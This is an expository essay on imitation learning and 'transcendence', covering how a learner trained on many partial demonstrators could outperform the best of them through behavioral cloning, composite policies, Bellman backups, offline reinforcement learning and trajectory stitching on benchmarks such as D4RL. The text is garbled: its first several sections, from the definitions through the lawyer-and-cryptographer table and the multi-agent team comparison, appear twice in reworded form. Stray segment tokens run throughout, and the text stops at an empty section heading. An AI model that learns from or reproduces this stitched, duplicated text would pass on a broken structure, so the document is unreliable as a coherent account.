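# Combining partial expertise from many demonstrators to outperform all of them

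## What it means to outperform every demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how others acted. A demonstrator is any person or program whose recorded behavior or writing serves as training data, such as a driver, a chess player, an older robot controller, or the author of a web page. Research papers usually call demonstrators "experts", which can mislead. For example, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for amateur chess players rated under 1000.

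A learner trained on many demonstrators who are good at different things might pick up the strengths of each and end up better than any of them. Training data often comes from thousands or millions of such demonstrators. Most people still expect a copy to be at best as good as the original, and the field mostly agrees. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2025 survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, says that the learner is not in general meant to do better than its source. That is a sensible default when there is only one demonstrator. With many, there is some dispute about whether the learner does outperform them all and what it takes.

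### Copying actions and predicting text

The discussion relies mostly on a few terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to earn rewards. At each moment, the learner faces a situation (such as a chess position or a camera image) and takes an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Following a policy from start to end produces a trajectory, which is one sequence of situations and actions, such as a complete game. A reward is a number that scores how good an action or outcome was. Records of behavior often lack rewards, so they show what somebody did but not how well it worked.

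Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to learn from such records. It treats each recorded situation as a question and the demonstrator's action as the right answer, and it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, training maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i),$$

where $s_h^i$ is the situation at step $h$ of trajectory $i$ and $a_h^i$ is the action that the demonstrator took there.

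In their first and longest phase of training, language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model learns to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is behavioral cloning. If the situation is the text so far, and each action appends the next token to it, then the sum above is exactly the language model's training objective. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) draws the same equivalence. It will matter later that a text prefix contains its whole history, while a camera image of a road does not show how the car got there.

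What does such training converge to? If 60% of the players who reach some position push a pawn and 40% move a knight, a perfectly trained model pushes the pawn 60% of the time. It matches the conditional distribution in the data, meaning the frequency of each action given the situation. With $k$ demonstrators that distribution is a mixture,

$$\bar f(y \mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x),$$

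where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ gives output $y$ to input $x$, and $g(i \mid x)$ is the share of the data on $x$ that comes from demonstrator $i$. Reward appears nowhere in it.

If every demonstrator answers every question equally often, so that each share is $1/k$, the mixture's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that exact imitation in their setting never beats the best demonstrator, even with unlimited data. Close imitation does not help much either. Rohatgi and colleagues note that when a trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's worst possible shortfall against its source equals the total variation distance between them, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This distance is the same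 in both directions, so it also limits how much the learner can outperform its source. To outperform every demonstrator, a learner must therefore depart from the mixture or learn from a mixture that already outperforms each of them.

### Transcendence, and why the test matters

Zhang and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name and its definition. Fix a test distribution $p_{\text{test}}$, which says how often each kind of question comes up, and a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. The score of any answerer $f$, human or machine, is its expected reward:

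$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Transcendence occurs when

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\text{model})>\max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\text{demonstrator } i).$$

The maximum covers only the people or programs that produced the training data, which may not include the best in the world. A chess model that beats every amateur it learned from has transcended them, even if a grandmaster could easily beat it. The inequality also compares averages over a test, so a model can satisfy it even if, on each question, at least one demonstrator does better.

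Suppose a model learns only from the writing of a lawyer and a cryptographer, whose scores here are made up. The lawyer wrote nine tenths of the text on law and one tenth of the text on cryptography, and the cryptographer wrote the rest. The model copies the resulting mixture exactly.

| Share of correct answers | Law questions | Cryptography questions | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 40% | 65% |
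| Cryptographer | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Average of the two | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Whichever is better on each subject | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model | 83% | 85% | 84% |

On the mixed test, the model beats both people by a wide margin. The same model loses to the lawyer on law alone and to the cryptographer on cryptography alone. With these numbers, it counts as transcendent only when law makes up between about 7% and 87% of the questions. The claim that the model outperforms every human who trained it is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the model was tested on.

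The same condition appears in the theory. Zhang and colleagues consider demonstrators who each answer perfectly in one subject and at random elsewhere. Their proof that a model can outperform all of them requires a test with questions from at least two of the subjects. On a test confined to one subject, that subject's specialist already has a perfect score, so a model can't do better.

### The average, the best, and the composite

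People who say that a group or model "beats its members" may mean that it beats the average member, the best member, or an imaginary composite that consults whoever is better on each subject. In the table, the average demonstrator scores 60% on the mixed test, the best 65%, and the composite 90%. Transcendence means beating the best demonstrator, so a model that scored 62% would beat the average but would not transcend its demonstrators.

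Psychologists who study human groups have long distinguished between outperforming the average member and outperforming the best one. *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (Meslec, Curseu and colleagues, 2014) defines "weak" synergy as the group's score minus the mean of its members' scores, and "strong" synergy as the group's score minus that of its best member. In one of the paper's experiments, 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups. Groups left to choose their own way of deciding scored about 2.5 points below their best member on average. Groups that had first seen scenarios of successful teams relying on their strongest member scored about 3 points above their best member.

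The upper two comparisons are easier to confuse, and confusing them can make a near-tie look like a large loss. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four AI models that discussed questions and then voted. These models conferred at answer time, unlike a single model trained on many sources, but the same comparisons apply. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, the best single model scored 29.0% and the team 28.0%. At least one model had the right answer on 47.5%. The paper's headline loss of 41.1% is the team's shortfall relative to that 47.5%. The team was only one question behind the best single model, which is well within noise. When the team was told which member was strongest on each question, its score rose to 36.0%, above the best model and still far below the composite. However, that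 information came from outside the team, so the result is little evidence of what the team could have worked out unaided.

I would not treat "at least one was right" as a fair target in any case.

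## What it means to outperform every demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of how others acted. A demonstrator is any person or program whose recorded behavior or writing serves as training data, such as a driver, a chess player, an older robot controller, or a web page's author. Research papers usually call demonstrators "experts", which can mislead. For example, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word even for amateur chess players rated under 1000.

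Training data often comes from thousands or millions of demonstrators who are good at different things. A learner might pick up the strengths of each and outperform all of them. Researchers disagree about when this happens and what it takes. Most people, including most in the field, expect a copy to be at best as good as the original. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write in their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) that the learner is not in general meant to do better than its source, which is a sensible default with a single demonstrator.

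### Copying actions and predicting text

This section uses a few terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn to earn rewards. At each moment the learner faces a situation, such as a chess position or a camera image, and takes an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Following a policy from start to end produces a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions such as a complete game. A reward is a number that scores how good an action or an outcome was. Records of behavior often lack rewards, so they show what somebody did but not how well it worked.

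Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to learn from such records. It treats each recorded situation as a question and the demonstrator's action as the right answer, and it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, training maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i),$$

where $s_h^i$ is the situation at step $h$ of trajectory $i$ and $a_h^i$ is the action that the demonstrator took there.

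Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model learns to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) both point out that this is a special case of behavioral cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action appends its token to the text. With these definitions, the sum above is exactly the language model's training objective. A text prefix contains its whole history, while a camera image of a road does not show how the car got there, and this difference will matter later.

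What does such training converge to? If 60% of the players who reach some position push a pawn and 40% move a knight, a perfectly trained model pushes the pawn 60% of the time. It matches the conditional distribution in the data, meaning the frequency of each action given the situation. With $k$ demonstrators that distribution is a mixture,

$$\bar f(y \mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x),$$

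where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ gives output $y$ to input $x$, and $g(i \mid x)$ is the share of the data on $x$ that comes from demonstrator $i$. Reward appears nowhere in it.

If every demonstrator answers every question equally often, each share is $1/k$ and the mixture's expected reward is the plain average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that exact imitation in their setting never beats the best demonstrator, even with unlimited data. Slightly inexact imitation cannot do much better than the mixture. Rohatgi and colleagues note that when a text's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner's largest possible shortfall from its source, across all reward functions, equals the total variation distance between them, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions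 are. That distance is the same in both directions, so it also limits how far the learner can exceed its source. A learner that beats every demonstrator must therefore either depart from the mixture or learn from a mixture that already beats every demonstrator in it.

### Transcendence, and why the test matters

Zhang and colleagues call the phenomenon transcendence. To define it, fix a test distribution $p_{\text{test}}$, which says how often each kind of question comes up, and a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. The score of any answerer $f$, human or machine, is its expected reward:

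$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Transcendence occurs when

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\text{model})>\max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\text{demonstrator } i).$$

The maximum covers only the people or programs that produced the training data, which need not include the best in the world. A chess model that beats every amateur it learned from has transcended them, though a grandmaster may still beat it easily. The inequality also compares averages over a whole test, so a model can satisfy it even if some demonstrator does better on each question.

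Suppose a model learns only from text by a lawyer and a cryptographer, whose scores in this example are made up. The lawyer wrote 90% of the text about law and 10% of the text about cryptography, and the cryptographer wrote the rest. The model copies the resulting mixture exactly.

| Share of correct answers | Law questions | Cryptography questions | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 40% | 65% |
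| Cryptographer | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Average of the two | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Whoever is better on each subject | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model | 83% | 85% | 84% |

On the mixed test, the model beats both people by a wide margin, but it loses to the lawyer on law alone and to the cryptographer on cryptography alone. With these numbers, it counts as transcendent only when law makes up between about 7% and 87% of the questions. So the claim that a model outperforms everyone who trained it is incomplete unless it specifies what they were tested on.

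The same condition appears in the theory. Zhang and colleagues consider demonstrators who each answer perfectly within one subject and at random elsewhere. Their proof that a model can outperform all of them requires a test that covers at least two of the subjects, because on a test of only one subject, the specialist already has a perfect score.

### The average, the best and the composite

People who say that a group or a model "beats its members" may mean that it beats the average member, the best member, or an imaginary composite that answers each question as whoever is better at that subject would. On the mixed test above, the average demonstrator scores 60%, the best scores 65%, and the composite scores 90%. A model that scores 62% would beat only the average. Transcendence means beating the best demonstrator, which on this test requires a score above 65%.

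Psychologists who study human groups distinguish between outperforming the average member and outperforming the best one. *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (Meslec, Curseu and colleagues, 2014) defines "weak" synergy as the group's score minus its members' mean score, and "strong" synergy as the group's score minus its best member's score. In one of the paper's experiments, 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups. Groups that chose their own way of deciding scored about 2.5 points below their best member on average. Groups that had first seen scenarios of successful teams relying on their strongest member scored about 3 points above their best member, though results varied widely in both conditions.

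It is easier to confuse the best member with the composite, and doing so can make a near-tie look like a large loss. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four AI models that discussed questions and then voted. Models conferring at answer time differ from one model trained on many sources, but the same comparisons apply. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, the best single model scored 29.0% and the team 28.0%. The composite, which counts a question as solved if at least one member had it right, reached 47.5%. The paper's headline loss of 41.1% is the team's shortfall relative to the composite. The team trailed the best single model by about one question, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. Telling the team which member was strongest on each question raised its score to 36.0%, above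 the best model but still far below the composite. Because the team was given this information, the gain is little evidence of what it could have worked out unaided.

Counting a question as solved if any demonstrator got it right is also a harsh standard, because it credits lucky guesses. If four models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one will be right 68% of the time. A fairer way to build the composite is to choose the demonstrator in advance, based on expected performance.

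*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) makes this idea precise for tasks with many steps. Let $V^k(s)$, the value of situation $s$ under demonstrator $k$, be the total future reward expected if that demonstrator took over in $s$ and carried on to the end. In every situation, the composite, or "max-following", policy does what the demonstrator with the highest value would do there. Its expected total reward is at least as high as every demonstrator's, from any starting situation. Suppose it follows Ann for a step because her value is highest. If it stayed with her, its expected reward would equal hers. It leaves her only when another demonstrator has a higher value in the new situation, so switching cannot lower the expected total.

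The gains can be large. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one demonstrator always goes left and another always goes right, and each earns 1/2. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gain has no upper limit. In a game on three squares in a row, with one point for each move to a neighboring square and none for pushing against the end, "always left" and "always right" each earn at most two points however long the game lasts. The composite walks back and forth and scores on every step.

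It is still possible to do better than the composite. The composite rates each demonstrator as if it would act alone from then on, so it can miss a plan that pays off only if several demonstrators take turns. Hussing and colleagues give an example in which the composite collects a tiny immediate reward and forgoes a large one that no single demonstrator would have reached. The composite also requires each demonstrator's value function, which recordings of behavior alone don't provide.

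### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), distinguish three ways in which a model could come out ahead of its sources.

Skill denoising works like a vote. When people make different mistakes on the same questions, their most common answer is right more often than any one of them. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is correct 68% of the time. A composite that can only choose one of the five to follow is correct 60% of the time. The gain disappears if all five share the same misconception.

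Skill selection is like referring questions to specialists, with legal questions going to the lawyer and questions about codes to the cryptographer. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can do this just by copying them. The model in the table reached 84% this way because most of the legal text came from the lawyer. If the two had written equally on everything, the same training would have given 60%. Abreu and colleagues prove more generally that, with two demonstrators, exact imitation can beat both only if, across the test, each tends to supply more of the data where that person is better. On single questions, selection can match the composite but never exceed it, because every answer still comes from one of the demonstrators.

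Skill generalization covers questions that no demonstrator could answer. Abreu and colleagues imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer reasoning together about whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. Neither knows enough alone, so sending the question to the better of the two would not help. To answer it, a model must combine what different authors knew, which is a stronger achievement than choosing between them. Experiments with chess games and with sets of linked, invented facts test how well each of the three mechanisms works in practice.

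### Four views and four questions

One view, common in reinforcement learning, is that combining demonstrators requires rewards, because copying alone gives no way to tell whose action to prefer when they disagree. Others answer that the errors of many imperfect demonstrators cancel out, so imitating them and choosing the most probable answer can be enough. A stronger claim is that a strong predictor must become more capable than the people it predicts, because predicting what many different authors will write can take more skill than writing any of it. Skeptics reply that knowledge from separate authors stays separate, so a model may learn two facts from two documents without combining them.

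These views differ on four questions that evidence can address. Can supervised learning, without rewards, join pieces of different trajectories into a better one? Can a model combine facts from separate documents internally, or only by writing out its reasoning? When a finished language model does combine them, did it learn to do so from prediction or from later reinforcement learning? And have language models yet combined scattered human knowledge into results that were new to everyone?

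## The view that combining demonstrators requires rewards

When two demonstrators act differently in the same situation, a learner that imitates their recordings will sometimes copy one and sometimes the other. To outperform both, it would have to copy the right one each time, and on this view it can't determine which one is right without a reward.

### Why exact imitation averages

The argument for this view starts with Zhang and colleagues' result that exact imitation never beats the best of $k$ demonstrators when they all answer every question equally often. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, so any remaining weakness must come from the training objective.

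The proof takes two steps. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the recorded answers and the model's answers. For each question, this quantity splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar f, f)=H(\bar f)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f).$$

The first part is the randomness of the recorded answers, which does not depend on the model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model $f$ equals the mixture $\bar f$ and positive otherwise. The best-fitting model $\hat f$ is therefore the mixture $\bar f$.

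The second step uses the fact that expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities. Writing $r_x(f_i)$ for demonstrator $i$'s expected reward on question $x$,

$$R(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_x(f_i)\Big]=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

The exact clone's score is an average of the demonstrators' scores, so it is strictly lower than the best demonstrator's whenever their overall scores differ. This holds for every test distribution and every reward function. A learner can avoid this limit by choosing its most probable answer instead of sampling, or by learning from data in which demonstrators answer more often where they are strong, but each approach breaks an assumption of the proof.

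### The same argument for whole routes

Most behavior takes many steps, which might seem to give a clone more opportunity to outperform its demonstrators, since it could follow one for a while and then another. Suppose demonstrators A and B travel from the same start to the same goal by routes that meet only at one junction along the way. A takes 2 steps to the junction and 8 more to the goal. B takes 7 steps to the junction and 3 more to the goal. The legs can be combined in four ways.

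| To the junction | To the goal | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| A's way (2) | A's way (8) | 10 |
| B's way (7) | B's way (3) | 10 |
| A's way (2) | B's way (3) | 5 |
| B's way (7) | A's way (8) | 15 |

If a clone trained on equally many recordings of A and B sees only its current position, it is equally likely to go either way at the start, and again at the junction. It therefore takes each of the four routes a quarter of the time, averaging 10 steps. It does combine the two demonstrators' routes, but it produces the worst combination as often as the best.

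The cancellation happens whatever the numbers are. An exact clone starts where the demonstrators start. If at some step it is in each situation as often as they are on average, and it copies their action frequencies there, then it also takes each action as often as they do, so it reaches each next situation as often as they do. The same then holds at every later step. (The argument is simplest if the situation includes the step number, as in the setup of Cheng and colleagues, but the average is the same without it.) A policy's total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each situation, so the clone earns the demonstrators' average reward.

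A model that reads the whole history, as language models do, behaves differently but does no better. After two steps along A's leg, the history matches only A's recordings, and in all of those the traveler reached the goal in 8 more steps. The model in effect identifies the traveler as A and continues as A would, so it never takes the 15-step route or the 5-step one. Real models may do something similar. Zhang and colleagues plotted the internal states of their chess model in two dimensions and concluded that it captures who is playing as well as who is ahead, although such plots are only suggestive.

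Taking the most common action every time does not help here either. If A supplied 60% of the recordings, a clone that sees only its position would take A's action at both the start and the junction, for a total of 10.

The best argument for the reward view may be the more general one that the same recordings can fit different goals. Suppose A and B were sightseers who wanted the walk to last. The best route would then be the one with 15 steps, but the recordings would be exactly the same. A method that uses only the recordings must produce the same policy in both cases, so it cannot choose the short route for commuters and the long one for sightseers. However, a learner can partly make up for the lack of a reward by assuming something about the demonstrators, such as that they usually choose well.

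### How value passes from one trajectory to another

Let each step cost one point, so that the reward is −1 per step and the goal is worth 0. Reinforcement learning computes the value of each situation, here the highest total future reward obtainable from it, with an update called a Bellman backup, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\,\big[\,r(s,a)+V(s')\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$, and the maximum runs over the actions available in $s$. Working backward from the goal, the last position before it is worth −1, the one before that −2, and so on up each leg. At the junction the two legs meet:

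$$V(\text{junction})=\max(-8,\,-3)=-3.$$

Continuing backward to the start gives

$$V(\text{start})=\max(-2-3,\;-7-3)=-5.$$

A policy that takes the best action at each point follows A to the junction and B from there, arriving in 5 steps. The −3 comes from B's recordings, and updates along A's recordings pass it back to the start. Updating the value of one situation from the estimated value of the next is called bootstrapping. It joins the two trajectories because both pass through the junction, which has a single value.

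The learner must also use the rewards in the right way. Both recorded trajectories have a total reward of −10, so keeping only the best trajectories or giving them more weight would change nothing. Whether a model can do better by conditioning on a desired total reward is discussed later.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a high-reward policy from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out. The backup above was safe because its maximum ranged over two recorded choices. In realistic tasks, a neural network estimates the value of every action, including ones that nobody took. Some of those estimates are too high by chance, and the maximum tends to pick them.

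Suppose the network assigns a value of −1 to walking into a wall by the junction. The backup then sets $V(\text{junction})$ to −1 and $V(\text{start})$ to −3, and the policy walks into the wall. A learner that could act would hit the wall and correct its estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action, and further backups spread the error to earlier situations. Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a major obstacle for the field.

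One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Conservative methods instead lower the estimated values of unrecorded actions, so that the wall's value falls below −3 and no longer sets the maximum. But this also makes a real but unrecorded shortcut look worse than it is.

In-sample methods avoid the problem by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, is a widely used example. It replaces the maximum with a lopsided average of the values of recorded actions, which it obtains by minimizing

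$$\ell_\tau^2(x)=|\tau-\mathbf{1}(x<0)|\,x^2,$$

where $x$ is the target value minus the current estimate. When $\tau$ is above one half, an estimate that is too low costs more than one that is equally far too high, so the result moves toward the best recorded action.

The junction has two recorded targets, −8 and −3. If they are equally common, the estimate that minimizes the loss is $-3\tau-8(1-\tau)$. With $\tau=0.5$ this is the average, −5.5, and the same calculation at the start gives −10, which is the clone's average. With $\tau=0.9$ the estimates are −3.5 at the junction and −6 at the start, and with $\tau=0.99$ they are −3.05 and −5.1. The estimate at the start approaches −5, the stitched route's true value, without the learner ever evaluating the wall.

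### Benchmarks that require joining

A test cannot easily show whether a learner joins pieces of trajectories if the recordings already include good complete ones. *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a collection of fixed datasets for offline reinforcement learning, therefore includes tasks that require joining pieces. In Maze2D, a simulated agent must reach a fixed goal in a flat maze. The recorded movements were not directed at that goal, so the learner has to find the shortest path by joining parts of them. AntMaze replaces the agent with a four-legged robot with eight joints and gives a reward only when the robot reaches the goal.

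In a third task, a robot arm in a kitchen has to complete several household jobs. One dataset shows the arm doing all the jobs in order, which *MAGE* (2026) describes as relatively easy for imitation. In another, called "mixed", no trajectory completes every job, so a learner that does so after training on this dataset has done something it was never shown.

On Maze2D's medium-sized maze, the recorded trajectories earn 3.98 on average and 47 at most, according to *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024). Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a desired total reward as part of its input, scored only slightly above that average. The paper repeats an earlier explanation that the model has difficulty joining trajectories. That may be right, but some recorded trajectories were far better than average, so the model also failed to reproduce the best trajectories in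 its training data.

D4RL remains in use. *GoldenStart* (2026) uses AntMaze, and *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) uses the mazes and the kitchen. The mazes are an imperfect test of combining expertise, though, because the recorded movements differ mainly in where they were going and much less in what the demonstrator was good at. Success in the mazes shows that a learner can join pieces of different movements, which is necessary for combining specialists but not the same thing.

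### Demonstrators on call

Cheng and colleagues study a more favorable setting, in which the demonstrators are programs that the learner can call on during training. Their benchmark in each situation is the value of the best demonstrator there,

$$f^{\max}(s)=\max_k V^k(s).$$

Max-following, the composite policy from the previous section, always earns at least this much. Cheng and colleagues aim instead for a policy that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest $r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[f^{\max}(s')]$. This policy has the same guarantee, and it can improve on a demonstrator that is best everywhere, which max-following would only copy. In other cases, max-following can do better.

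The junction example shows how modest the guarantee can be. Each demonstrator alone needs 10 steps, so $f^{\max}(\text{start})=-10$, and the learner is guaranteed only to need no more than 10. Suppose that A and B, if placed on each other's first leg, would turn back to the start. After one step in either direction, the better demonstrator still has 9 steps to go, so looking one step ahead gives a tie. If the learner goes A's way, it switches to B at the junction and needs 5 steps in all, but if it goes B's way, it needs 10. Looking two steps ahead would break the tie, because it would reach the junction, which has a value of −3. MAMBA, the algorithm that Cheng and colleagues propose, has a setting $\lambda$ that controls how far ahead it looks. At $\lambda=0$ it looks one step ahead, and at $\lambda=1$ it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which can find the best policy but needs much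 more experience.

In practice nobody hands the learner the values $V^k$, so it has to estimate them. In each round it acts until a random moment, and then a randomly chosen demonstrator takes over and finishes the task. The total reward after the switch is one sample of that demonstrator's value in that situation. The learner then performs the whole task itself and uses the estimates to adjust its policy. After $N$ rounds, the expected reward of its best policy so far is at least

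$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k V^k(s_0)\big]+\Delta-\varepsilon-O\!\left(\beta+\sqrt{\nu/N}\right).$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting situation, $\Delta\ge 0$ is the gain from looking ahead, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss if the learner's network cannot represent the target policy. The last term covers systematic error ($\beta$) and noise ($\nu$) in the feedback. More rounds reduce the effect of the noise but not of the systematic error, which includes mistakes in the estimated values. An error in any one demonstrator's values can change which demonstrator looks best, so the values have to be accurate for all of them, and each additional demonstrator needs its own data.

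Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA in four simulated control tasks, using up to eight partly trained networks as demonstrators. In the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best demonstrator scored 87 and the worst 9. Adding strictly weaker demonstrators to the best one could speed up learning, but the benefit shrank in the more complex tasks, where the same amount of interaction had to cover more value estimates. Even with only one demonstrator, MAMBA outperformed standard reinforcement learning and an earlier imitation algorithm, so not all of its advantage comes from combining several. Cheng and colleagues attribute MAMBA's improvement over the demonstrators to reward information, which behavioral cloning lacks.

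Later work has tried to make this approach less demanding. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) has the learner choose which demonstrator to call on instead of picking one at random. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) extends the set of demonstrators so that the learner can keep improving even when all the original ones are poor. These methods still need rewards, an environment to act in, and demonstrators who can take over from any situation, none of which are available to someone who wants to learn from a million web pages.

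### Manufacturing the missing trajectory

Another option with fixed recordings is to put joined trajectories into the dataset and then train on it as usual. Hepburn and Montana go through each recorded step and look for a better next situation in another trajectory. They accept a candidate only if it has a higher estimated value than the original next situation and a learned model of the environment rates it at least as reachable. A second model supplies an action that would lead to the new situation, and a third supplies the reward. The new trajectory replaces the old one, and they train a policy on the resulting dataset with plain behavioral cloning.

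D4RL scores a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. On data from a simulated hopping robot, half from a mediocre policy and half from an expert one, adding the joins raised cloning's score from 62.3 to 94.8. On a similar dataset for a running robot, the score rose from 60.7 to 86.9. Rewards were used to choose the joins, but the final learner did not use them.

But these gains do not show the clone beating its best demonstrator. Clones trained only on expert recordings scored 111.0 on the hopping task and 92.9 on the running task, and in both cases joining mostly recovered the performance lost by including the mediocre half of the data. The datasets from a single mediocre policy are more relevant because they contain no expert to catch up with. On those, the average rose only from 57.9 to 62.1.

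*DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) addresses trajectories that never come near each other. Ordinary backups can combine trajectories that cross, and often those that nearly cross, because a value network gives similar situations similar values, but distant trajectories have no shared point where backups can connect them. DiffStitch generates a connecting segment from the end of a low-reward trajectory to the beginning of a high-reward one. A generative model estimates how many steps the segment needs and fills in the situations along it. Other models add actions and rewards, and a final check discards any segment that departs too far from the environment's predicted behavior.

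Across nine locomotion datasets, the extra data raised the average score of IQL from 79.5 to 83.8 and that of TD3+BC, a method that keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, from 75.4 to 80.2. An existing method that generates individual steps without joining trajectories raised IQL to 83.1, so joining may account for little of IQL's gain. The same method raised TD3+BC only to 75.8, which is stronger evidence that joining helps. In one test, learners trained on the invented data alone scored about 0, against more than 90 with the original recordings.

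Two methods from 2025 pay more attention to whether one situation can be reached from another. Distance in space is a poor guide to this, because two points on opposite sides of a wall are close together but may be many steps apart. Both methods learn a map of situations in which the distance between two points approximates the fewest steps between them. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the map to choose where a bridge should lead, and checks the planned actions against a learned model of the environment. On a set of mazes and manipulation tasks, it raised the average score from 36.1 to 45.5 with IQL and from 55.5 to 65.7 with a newer algorithm, FQL. DiffStitch reached 39.0 and 58.9 on the same tasks. In the largest ant maze, however, IQL scored 0 with or without the new data.

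In *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) combine trajectories without generating new data. They group nearby situations from different trajectories into the nodes of a graph and connect nodes that are a few steps apart. A standard shortest-path search then finds a route to the goal, and a separate policy learns to move from one node to the next. In the junction example, the graph would need little more than the start, the junction and the goal, and the search would do the same arithmetic as the backup.

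Their hardest test uses short recorded fragments in a giant ant maze. The table gives scores for two maze sizes. "Goal-conditioned" means the learner is told which goal to reach.

| Method | Medium maze, short fragments | Giant maze, short fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned behavioral cloning | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Goal-conditioned IQL | 26.6 | 0.0 |
| HIQL, the best earlier method on the giant maze | 92.0 | 1.0 |
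| Graph-assisted stitching | 98.1 | 88.3 |

The last row is strong evidence that joining fragments can produce behavior far beyond any recording, since no single fragment comes close to crossing the giant maze. The second row fits less well with the view that rewards are what matter. IQL learned from the rewards by bootstrapping but still did worse than plain cloning in the medium maze and no better in the giant one. Its value estimates seem to become too unreliable over long distances to guide each step, whereas the graph search only needs accurate estimates of short distances. Rewards can in principle identify the right join, but a method still has to carry that information across hundreds of steps. Work on joining continues, including on robot data in *NEEDLEWORK* (2026).

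### When nobody recorded a reward

An obvious objection is that most records of human behavior have no rewards attached. Drivers do not score each turn, and authors do not grade each sentence. If combining demonstrators required a human-supplied score at every step, almost all existing data would be unusable.

Demonstrators can be combined without reward labels. In the junction example, nobody had to label anything because the −1 per step is a count of steps. Baek and colleagues apply the same idea to recordings without rewards. They treat situations from the dataset as possible goals, subtract one point for each step before the goal is reached, and learn the distances by bootstrapping with the lopsided loss described above. The training signal comes entirely from the order of events in the recordings, and the user names the actual goal only when the policy runs.

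Counting steps works when doing well means reaching a recognizable situation quickly, as it does in many tasks, including navigation and assembly. However, it doesn't measure which goals are worth reaching, or whether a slower route was slower for a good reason, such as safety. It is also hard to apply to most writing. A legal brief has no final state that a program can recognize as success, and rewarding speed would favor badly written briefs. For such text, the reward view implies that a model trained only to predict will do no better than the mixture of people it learned from, unless their patterns of agreement and disagreement contain enough information to replace the reward.

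## The view that many imperfect demonstrators correct one another

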